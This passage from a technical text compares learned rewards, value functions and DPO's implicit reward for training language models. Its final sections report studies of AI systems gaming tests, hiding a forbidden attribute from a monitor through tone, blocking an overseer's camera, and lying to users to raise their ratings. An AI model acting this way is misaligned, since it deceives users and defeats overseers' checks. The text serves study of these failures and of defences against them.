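So far the whole answer has been one action. But its log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum over tokens too, and Rafailov and colleagues worked out what each term means. Let $V^*(s)$ be the highest return, penalty included, that a model can expect from unfinished text $s$. For a token $a$ that turns $s$ into $s'$,

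$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^*(s') - V^*(s).$$

The right-hand side is the reward shaped with $V^*$, which is the optimal advantage. With $\beta = 1$, $V^*$ in the example is 0.62 for the prompt, 0.86 after Split and 0.30 after Guess, which gives these scores:

| Answer | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split, right | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
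| Split, wrong | 0.24 | −0.86 | −0.62 |
| Guess, right | −0.32 | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Guess, wrong | −0.32 | −0.30 | −0.62 |

The sums differ by 1, as the rewards do. The scores also show that Split is the better opening, and the trained model chooses it 64 per cent of the time. Some scores are above zero, unlike the corridor's optimal advantages, because the penalty keeps the best policy from always taking the best token.

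If the reference model's log-probability counts as part of the reward, the *logits*, the raw scores from which a language model computes its probabilities, are values of $Q^*$, up to a scale and a constant for each prefix. This is what Rafailov and colleagues mean by calling a language model a Q-function. As with contrastive preference learning, any such model is optimal for some reward, so the claim says something about people's preferences only under further assumptions:

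- The judge follows the Bradley–Terry model and compares complete answers to the same prompt.
- Later rewards count in full, and adding a token has only one possible result.
- The reference model gives every possible answer some probability.
- Training has found the best policy, from enough comparisons to determine it.

The second condition holds automatically for a single answer but not for a conversation, where the user's replies are partly random. Rafailov and colleagues nevertheless suggest applying the method to conversations. *Token-level Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) uses the regret model to derive a token-level loss.

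There is little direct evidence that DPO assigns credit to the right tokens. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The token scores changed mainly at these two errors, but this is one of a few examples they inspected by eye.

They also tested whether looking for the most probable answer works like a search guided by a reward and a value function, as it should if the scores are advantages. When the search kept five candidate answers at each step instead of one, GPT-4 preferred the model's summaries to the human-chosen ones 10 to 15 per cent more often. With more candidates, the summaries became very long and GPT-4 preferred them less often, as happens when a program exploits errors in a reward.

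The theory also explains why DPO makes even the chosen answers less probable, which had puzzled developers. Averaged over the reference model's own answers, the implicit reward equals $-\beta$ times a KL divergence, so it is never positive. In the example it is −0.12. Developers often train the reference model on the chosen answers first, so the probability of those answers has to fall on average as DPO moves the model away from the reference.

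### Is the implicit reward as good as an explicit one?

Anyone who has trained a model with DPO can use its implicit reward to judge other models' answers. Razin and colleagues compared this with an ordinary reward model, using the same six language models, preference data and loss for both. The table shows how often each picked the better answer:

| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
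|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Same kind of data | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | Reworded or translated answers | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97% | 97% |
| Mathematics | Other mathematics questions | 99% | 52% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The implicit reward did badly when the wording changed but the task did not. Razin and colleagues attribute this to how each reward is computed. An explicit reward depends on the network's internal summary of the whole text, which is similar for answers with similar meanings, whereas an implicit reward depends on the probabilities of particular tokens. Training that makes "Yes" more likely takes probability away from "Sure", even though the two mean the same thing.

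In a test with hand-written agreements and disagreements, the explicit and implicit rewards both ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only 2 per cent of the time, far worse than guessing. Razin and colleagues also proved that DPO never changes the difference in reward between two tokens absent from the training data, provided that answers are one token long and the network's internal representations stay fixed.

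They reject another explanation, that an implicit reward is harder to learn because the model must also learn to write good answers. They trained models to recognise routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit reward was right on 99 per cent of new examples, slightly more than the explicit one, yet the same model never wrote such a route.

The implicit reward's better score on mathematics and code after chat training remains unexplained. Later results mostly favour explicit rewards. On *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, a DPO model scored 55 and the best explicit reward model scored 70, but the two were trained on different data. Nikulkov compared the two kinds of reward on the same data with an 8-billion-parameter model. The implicit reward was right for 83 per cent of complete answers and the ordinary reward model for 90 per cent.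 Halfway through the answer, however, the implicit reward was right 78 per cent of the time and the ordinary reward model 52 per cent. This fits the theory, because the sum of the implicit rewards so far is $V^*$ of the unfinished text minus a constant for the prompt.

The scores of single tokens are less reliable. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, by Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), argues that training on whole answers hardly constrains how the total divides among tokens. Unlimited comparisons of every possible answer would determine the division, because the probabilities at each step must add up to 1 and only the scores in the table above would fit. But a real dataset may contain only one pair of answers to a prompt, such as "Split, right" and "Guess, wrong". A model fits that pair equally well by choosing Split 73 per cent of the time and changing nothing else, or by keeping the original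 odds of Split and Guess and finishing correctly 95 per cent of the time after Split and 65 per cent after Guess. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the tokens with the largest implicit rewards also change considerably during training.

Gao, Chen and colleagues keep the implicit form but train it on every prefix. They average the implicit rewards over the tokens so far and train this average to predict whether the finished answer will be correct. They tested the method on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first mistake in a mathematical solution and is scored out of 100. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the new method scored 45.6, the DPO reward 42.4 and an explicit token-level model 45.3. With a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the scores were 39.1, 27.8 and 38.2, in the same order.

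The new method did no better than DPO at choosing among complete answers on the larger model, so the training target seems to account for much of the weakness in judging steps. These tests did not include paraphrases, where Razin and colleagues found the largest gap.

### Correct steps and useful steps

A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, not just the result. The term is used for models that score two different quantities. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) scores whether a step is correct, while *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) scores a value, the chance that the final answer will be right given the steps so far. A step that restates the question is correct but does not change that chance, and a wrong step may hardly lower it if the model writing the solution usually corrects its mistakes.

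Checking correctness usually requires people to label every step. A program can estimate the chance of success from each step by having a model finish the solution several times and counting the successes. This count is noisy evidence of correctness. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that a wrong step scores well if the model later corrects itself, and a right step scores badly if the model later fails.

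In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) argue that a step's score should be the *change* in the chance of success, which is its advantage. Suppose a program can keep only one of two unfinished solutions. In one, the latest step lowered the chance of success from 0.60 to 0.55. In the other, it raised the chance from 0.20 to 0.40. A program that goes by $Q$ keeps the first, although its last step did harm. Setlur and colleagues add the two considerations together and score a step by

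$$Q^\pi(s,a) + \alpha A^\mu(s,a),$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training and $\mu$ is another model, the *prover*, whose chance of success measures progress.

The prover has to differ from $\pi$, because a policy gradient algorithm already uses the advantages of $\pi$, and adding them again contributes nothing new. It must also be neither too weak nor too strong. Suppose $\pi$ would succeed 5 per cent of the time after one step and 15 per cent after another. A prover that makes $K$ attempts and keeps the best succeeds with probability $1-(1-Q^\pi)^K$:

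| Attempts | After the first step | After the second step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| 32 | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 128 | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.001 |

A prover that succeeds from any step gives useful and useless steps the same $Q$ value. When Setlur and colleagues trained a model on the $Q$ values of a strong prover, the model learned to rephrase the question and never solved it.

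The experiments tested the method on competition mathematics with Gemma 2 models, which are small and old by current standards. Search guided by these scores was over 8 per cent more accurate than choosing among complete solutions with an outcome reward model. In reinforcement learning, training with the combined score gave over 7 per cent higher accuracy than training with the outcome alone, and reached the same accuracy about six times faster. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best even for the 9-billion-parameter model.

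Setlur and colleagues relate their bonus to potential-based shaping, but it lacks shaping's guarantee of leaving the best policy unchanged. Over a whole solution, the prover's advantages add up to the final outcome minus the prover's chance of success at the start, so a full shaping reward would only rescale the original objective. Their update instead credits each step with only its own advantage, not later ones, which can change which policy is best. Their theorem therefore also requires that the prover's advantages not conflict too strongly with the model's.

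Rewarding correctness has a different weakness. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes models that learned to split simple operations into many needless steps because part of their reward was the average correctness of the steps. Progress scores are less vulnerable to this because splitting a step does not alter the total change in the chance of success.

Step labels still help a great deal. On ProcessBench, a version of Nikulkov's model that learned only from final answers scored 44.9, while a model that learned from step labels and had nine times as many parameters scored 78.3. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) creates labels automatically by measuring how far a step moves the model towards the known answer. On PRMBench, another test of step scores, this method beat that of Setlur and colleagues by 11 per cent.

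### Contrastive losses for text

In *Learning Goal-Conditioned Representations for Language Reward Models*, Nath, Slack and colleagues (2024) adapted the contrastive method of Eysenbach and colleagues to reward models. They trained the network to give similar internal representations to a token from a preferred answer and a later token from the same answer, and to push the representation of a token from the rejected answer away from that of a token in the preferred one. They also trained it on the usual preference loss at the same time. After training, the value of an unfinished answer is the similarity between its representation and the average representation of many good finished answers.

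The additional loss made the reward model better at separating right from wrong solutions, by up to 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On general conversations, its accuracy rose from 68.2 to 70.5 per cent. The researchers then took 50 solutions to each problem, discarded those whose value fell below zero, and chose the answer by a vote among the rest. This raised accuracy from 55.6 to 59.6 per cent on the harder of two mathematics benchmarks. Stopping each discarded solution as soon as its value turned negative would have saved over half of the tokens. Gains from reinforcement learning were smaller, averaging 1.7 percentage points.

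Nath and colleagues describe the similarity as an approximate $Q$ function, but the usual proof of this does not apply. The original method draws its negatives from the futures of all stored actions. Nath and colleagues always draw them from rejected answers, so the network can lower its loss by recognising bad text regardless of what came before it. The starting token also always comes from a preferred answer, so the network never learns directly what follows a bad beginning. The results suggest that the scores are useful for picking out promising solutions, but they do not suggest that the scores are calibrated values.

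Cui and colleagues apply a contrastive loss to answers that a program has already checked. Within each group, a correct answer gets a higher reward if its representation is close to that of another correct answer and far from the rest. They want to favour sound reasoning over lucky guesses, and assume that correct solutions resemble each other while mistakes vary. They report consistent gains on mathematics benchmarks. The method compares whole answers, so it cannot locate the faulty step. It also lowers the reward of a correct solution that takes an unusual route, but by at most 0.5, so the solution still gets a higher reward than a wrong one.

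## When to learn the reward and when the value

The same comparisons and nearly the same loss can produce either a reward function or a value function, so the choice depends mostly on what happens after training, such as whether the environment changes and how hard an algorithm optimises the score. It also depends on how scarce data is and whether the agent or the judge predicts the consequences of each action.

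### When the environment changes

If we swap the corridor's controls, the reward of 1 for entering cell 4 is still correct, but the old $Q^*$ table is wrong in every cell. An agent that follows the table from cell 3 keeps pressing "right", moves left to cell 0 and stays there, for a return of 0. An agent that has the reward and learns the new dynamics can plan again and do as well as before.

The reward has this advantage only if it describes the outcome. A designer could instead store the reward as a table indexed by cell and action, with a 1 for "right" in cell 3. The two versions agree on every step before the swap. After the swap, the table gives a reward of 1 for a step away from the exit, so the best plan under the table is to move back and forth between cells 3 and 2 forever, for an apparent return of about 5.3.

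Some value functions survive the swap too. $V^*$ does not change, because every cell is still as far from the exit as it was. An agent with $V^*$, the reward and the new dynamics can choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A different change makes $V^*$ wrong as well. Let the controls work normally again, but let a step left from cell 0 lead straight into cell 4. The best move from cell 1 is now left, which the old values do not reflect. These are the returns:

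| What the agent keeps | Swapped controls, from cell 1 | Shortcut, from cell 0 | Shortcut, from cell 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for entering cell 4, planning again | 0.81 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Reward and old $V^*$, looking one step ahead | 0.81 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Old $Q^*$ | 0 | 0.729 | 0.81 |

This best case for rewards assumes that the reward is right. Learned rewards often do worse. For example, a disabled robot trained on AIRL's reward scored less than half as much as one trained on the true reward. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, ran an easier test that kept the environment the same and changed only the agent. They learned a reward for a simulated running robot from 2,000 comparisons, which a program labelled using the true reward. They froze the learned reward and trained new agents on it from scratch.

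When the original agent practised more between rounds of comparisons, it ran better but the new agents did worse. With 8 million steps of practice, almost all the clips in the comparisons showed good running, while with 1 million they ranged from bad to good. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the reward network in the 8-million-step case learned little about how to get from flailing to running, which is what a new agent has to learn. They argue that a method with this weakness trains a policy and does not really learn a reward. More practice did not hurt new agents in a small grid world, so the problem depends on the task.

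A learned reward can also match the true one for the wrong reasons. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) describes a network trained directly on the true rewards in recordings of an expert in a grid world. Its outputs matched the true reward closely there, but differed significantly in a changed version of the world. An agent optimising those outputs would have headed for an object that destroys the goal, and would have earned no true reward.

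Restricting what the reward can depend on removes some of these accidental cues. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues fit only a few weights and never sample the environment, so their reward cannot depend on a particular agent's habits. When the true reward generated the preferences, their method needed no more labels than a method that compared real trajectories.

### Small errors and hard optimisation

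Even a reward that is almost perfect on its training data can lead to a terrible policy. Suppose a learned reward for the original corridor is exactly right except for the step into the wall, where it gives 0.2 instead of 0. If one in a thousand recorded steps is a step into the wall, the average error is only 0.0002. But under this reward, walking into the wall forever is worth $0.2/(1-0.9) = 2$. An agent that optimises it turns round even in cell 3, because going back to the wall is worth $0.9^3 \times 2 \approx 1.46$ and leaving is worth 1.

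In general, if the average absolute error is $\varepsilon$ and a step makes up a share $d$ of the data, the error on that step can be as large as $\varepsilon/d$. Optimisation can then lead the agent to repeat exactly that step. If every possible step has a share of at least $d_{\min}$, the agent loses at most

$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{d_{\min}(1-\gamma)}$$

compared with the best policy. A low enough average error therefore does guarantee a good policy, but it may have to be absurdly low. With $d_{\min} = 0.001$, keeping the loss below 0.0729, the cost of a single step into the wall, requires an average error below about 0.000004. In a task with millions of states, most steps appear in no recording, and the formula guarantees nothing.

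McKinney and colleagues observed this failure in a two-room grid where the agent earned reward for staying in the inner room. The original agent rarely went outside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outer room, and the networks sometimes assigned high rewards there by accident. Some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing. When the researchers averaged the rewards of five networks, which reduced these accidental rewards, every new agent did at least as well as the original. The original agents performed about equally well with one network or five, so watching them would not have revealed the problem. The problem also affects real robots. Liang, Lin and colleagues cite an experiment in which learned reward models overrated unsafe behaviour that people rejected.

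Unlike an error in the reward, an error in a value function does harm only where it occurs. Adding the same 0.2 to $Q^*$ for the step into the wall raises it from 0.656 to 0.856. An agent in cell 0 now prefers the wall to going right and gets stuck, as it did with the faulty reward. But an agent in cell 1, 2 or 3 still walks to the exit, because it takes the best-scoring action in its own cell and does not plan a route to the error.

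This protection depends on doing no further training with the values. Temporal-difference learning tends to spread overestimates from one state to another, and an actor trained to produce high-scoring actions tends to favor those that the critic overestimates. A value can also be wrong in more ways than a reward, since it must account for everything that follows an action.

### Which function takes less data

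Developers of language models face a version of this choice. They can learn a reward from preferences and then optimise it, or use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the preferences in one stage. The two-stage approach usually works better, which is puzzling because neither the reward model nor the answers the policy generates during training add information about people's preferences beyond what was in the original data.

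Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) proved in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that learning a reward model first should make no difference if the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same scores and training finds the optimum. They then compared the two approaches on summaries of Reddit posts, using DPO for both to keep the comparison fair. The direct version learned from people's preferences. In the two-stage version, a reward model trained on the same preferences ranked 25 new summaries of each post, and DPO learned from the best and the worst. The two-stage version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 percentage points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used only a fraction of the data.

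They propose that the reward is simpler than the policy, and that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples. In a maze, learning the reward requires seeing that reaching the exit without crossing walls is better than anything else, while learning the policy directly requires examples that show the best direction in every cell. If the first stage finds a simple reward, the second only has to search the policies that are optimal for simple rewards, a small part of all possible policies.

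Learning a value $Q$ from preferences is about as hard as learning the policy, because one simple formula turns $Q$ into a policy. Swamy and colleagues therefore place DPO, whose scores act as a Q-function, among the methods with the harder learning problem.

Their hypothesis predicts that the two-stage approach loses its advantage when the reward is no simpler than the policy. They tested this in two ways:

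- **Two-word summaries.** The policy hardly has to plan. The second stage improved the win rate by only about one percentage point.
- **Scoring by overlap.** The reward was ROUGE-L, which measures how many words of a human-written summary appear in the same order. A model that knew this reward exactly would have to know the human summaries, and could then simply copy them. The second stage brought no improvement.

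Both results fit this explanation, but both tests changed more than the complexity of the reward. Two words leave little room for improvement, and a reward model that isn't given the human summary may learn ROUGE-L badly. The effect of the reward model's size is better evidence. A reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at picking the best of several summaries, and a much larger one was no better.

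The reward is also not always the simpler function. In the original corridor, "always go right" solves the task and is at least as simple as the rule that only entering cell 4 gives a reward.

Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out when each approach wins. They first assumed unlimited data and perfect training, so that only the limits of the networks matter:

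| Which network can represent its target? | Better approach |
|---|---|
| Both | Neither |
| Reward model only | Two-stage |
| Policy only | Direct |
| Neither | Depends on the task and the networks |

In the second row, the two-stage approach finds the highest-return policy that the weak network can represent. Direct training finds the policy that best fits the preferences, which may have a lower return. In the third row, errors in the reward model cause the second stage to optimize the wrong reward, while direct training needs no reward model. "Better" here means never worse and sometimes strictly better.

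Experiments with GPT-2 Large, a small, old model, agreed with the middle two rows. Shi and colleagues weakened the policy by freezing half its layers, and the reward model by training only its last part. But their strong reward model was the true reward, so the two-stage approach had nothing to learn in its first stage.

With limited data, the two approaches can differ even when both networks are good enough. Shi and colleagues analysed a task with two tokens and a reward that depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. After $n$ comparisons, the squared error in reward differences is at most about

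$$\frac{k\log d}{n}$$

for the reward model, and at least about $d/n$ for DPO. If 10 of 1,000 features matter, DPO's error is about 14 times as large, ignoring constant factors. The arithmetic example from the last section shows why. "Split" and "Guess" both earn a reward of 0 as opening lines, but DPO has to learn scores of 0.24 and −0.32 for them, because its scores include the value of what follows. That value depends on how the reference model would continue, so it can involve every feature even when the reward involves only a few.

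The proof does not establish a practical advantage for the reward model. The reward model reaches the smaller error by searching for the best small set of features, which is usually too slow. A faster method has a guarantee of about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$, but the lower limit for DPO holds only when $n$ is at least about $d^2$, and with that much data the faster method's guarantee is weaker than DPO's. In experiments, however, an ordinary reward model still judged answers better than DPO's implicit reward did as the data shrank from 9,000 to 1,000 comparisons.

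The points above concern human preferences, which are hard to collect. The case for learning a value is stronger when the comparisons come from an agent's own recordings, as in contrastive reinforcement learning, because those examples are easy to collect.

### Whose foresight the agent uses

An agent that optimises a reward works out the consequences of its actions itself, so it can find plans that human judges would never have thought of. If people judge decisions, as the regret model assumes, an agent that acts on their judgements relies on their foresight instead.

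Paul Christiano, who later led the 2017 preference experiments, took this to its limit in a proposal reproduced in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. For each action, the agent estimates how an overseer would rate it after thinking at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. The ratings act as action values, so their sizes matter. Suppose the agent thinks a bridge has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and believes the overseer knows whether it will. If the overseer rates the best action 1 and every other action 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent drives across. But if a safe crossing is worth 1 and a collapse is worth −1,000, the expected value of crossing is about −9.

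Christiano expected such an agent's failures to be mild. A careless overseer would produce a careless agent, whereas a badly chosen goal could produce an agent that secretly works against its users. The drawback is that the agent acts only on ideas that look good to the overseer. In chess, it would play the moves the overseer considers good, even if it knew better ones. To address this, Christiano proposed strengthening the overseer gradually, with help from earlier agents.

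Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The agent receives the ordinary reward for each step plus an *approval reward*, an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. It then maximises

$$r(s,a) + r_{\text{approval}}(s,a)$$

for the current step only, as if the discount factor were 0. The overseer must not see what actually follows. If the approval equals $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^*(s')]$, the sum is $Q^*(s,a)$ and the agent acts optimally. If it comes from the value function of an imperfect expert, the policy improvement theorem guarantees that the agent does at least as well as the expert.

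MONA is meant to prevent *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high return through a series of steps that its designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning on two tasks with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and used the same rewards for each step in both.

In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An evaluator checked that the tests were correct but not that they were thorough. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct tests that all had the same answer, so that trivial code would pass. It earned a higher reward than with MONA but did worse on hidden tests.

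In the second, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the rewritten text. In the synthetic data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored higher than it could have without using nationality, yet almost never triggered a monitor that penalised mentioning it. It had learned to pass on the information through tone, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. With MONA, it scored about as well as possible without nationality, and changing the nationality made no difference. The monitor had little effect, since the results were much the same when the researchers accidentally reversed its penalty.

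A third experiment tested the effect of poor foresight in the overseer. An agent on a grid earned 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, but the episode ended if a camera saw a box go in. By first blocking the camera with one of the two boxes, the agent could push both in and earn 2. The approval came from the value function of a policy that pushed in one box without blocking the camera, with varying amounts of random noise added. Without noise, an agent that optimised one step at a time did the job as intended, while agents that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera. With more noise, agents with short planning horizons failed to finish more often. But even with a lot of noise, some planning horizon was long enough to finish the job and too short to discover the benefit of blocking the camera. In this small example, the agent cheated when it planned far ahead on a flawed reward, whereas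 errors in the value made it less competent.

MONA cannot prevent cheating that takes a single step, such as writing code that stores the expected answers. It also makes agents less capable. Farquhar and colleagues point to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that expert players at first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. An agent trained on those players' approval would probably never have learned it. The researchers considered MONA unnecessary for the systems of early 2025 and intended it for later systems whose plans people might be unable to evaluate.

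### When people predict badly

People's predictions can also be wrong in ways an agent learns to exploit. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to advise a shopper, played by another language model, who could not see the products' features. The shopper's utility was 0 for buying nothing, −1 for buying a product that did not meet their requirement, 1 for buying the cheapest product that did, and less than 1 for buying a more expensive one that did.

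When shoppers rated the advice before finding out what they had bought, their satisfaction rose during training while their utility fell below zero. One model told a customer who needed 8K resolution that two televisions had it, although neither did. The remedy was to simulate the purchase and its outcome before asking for the rating. The rating then measures something closer to the return the shopper received than to the value they expected.

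Liang, Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in a study with 200 people:

| Result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two models seemed equally helpful until people learned what they had bought. MONA would not have prevented this, because a model can make a false claim about a television in a single step.

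Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless advise against letting ratings depend on outcomes. In another test on the loan task, they based approval on what a frozen copy of the decision-maker did with the rewritten application. The model soon learned to steer that copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality influenced the decisions again.

The difference probably lies in what the agent can influence. A shop assistant cannot change a television's resolution, so revealing it to the judge removes the reward for lying. In the loan task, the agent could influence the decision used as evidence of its success. Outcomes are therefore a better guide than predictions when they arrive soon enough and the agent cannot tamper with them, or when someone can simulate them well. Liang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss consequences that develop over many stages. Those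 consequences are probably also the hardest for a judge to foresee.
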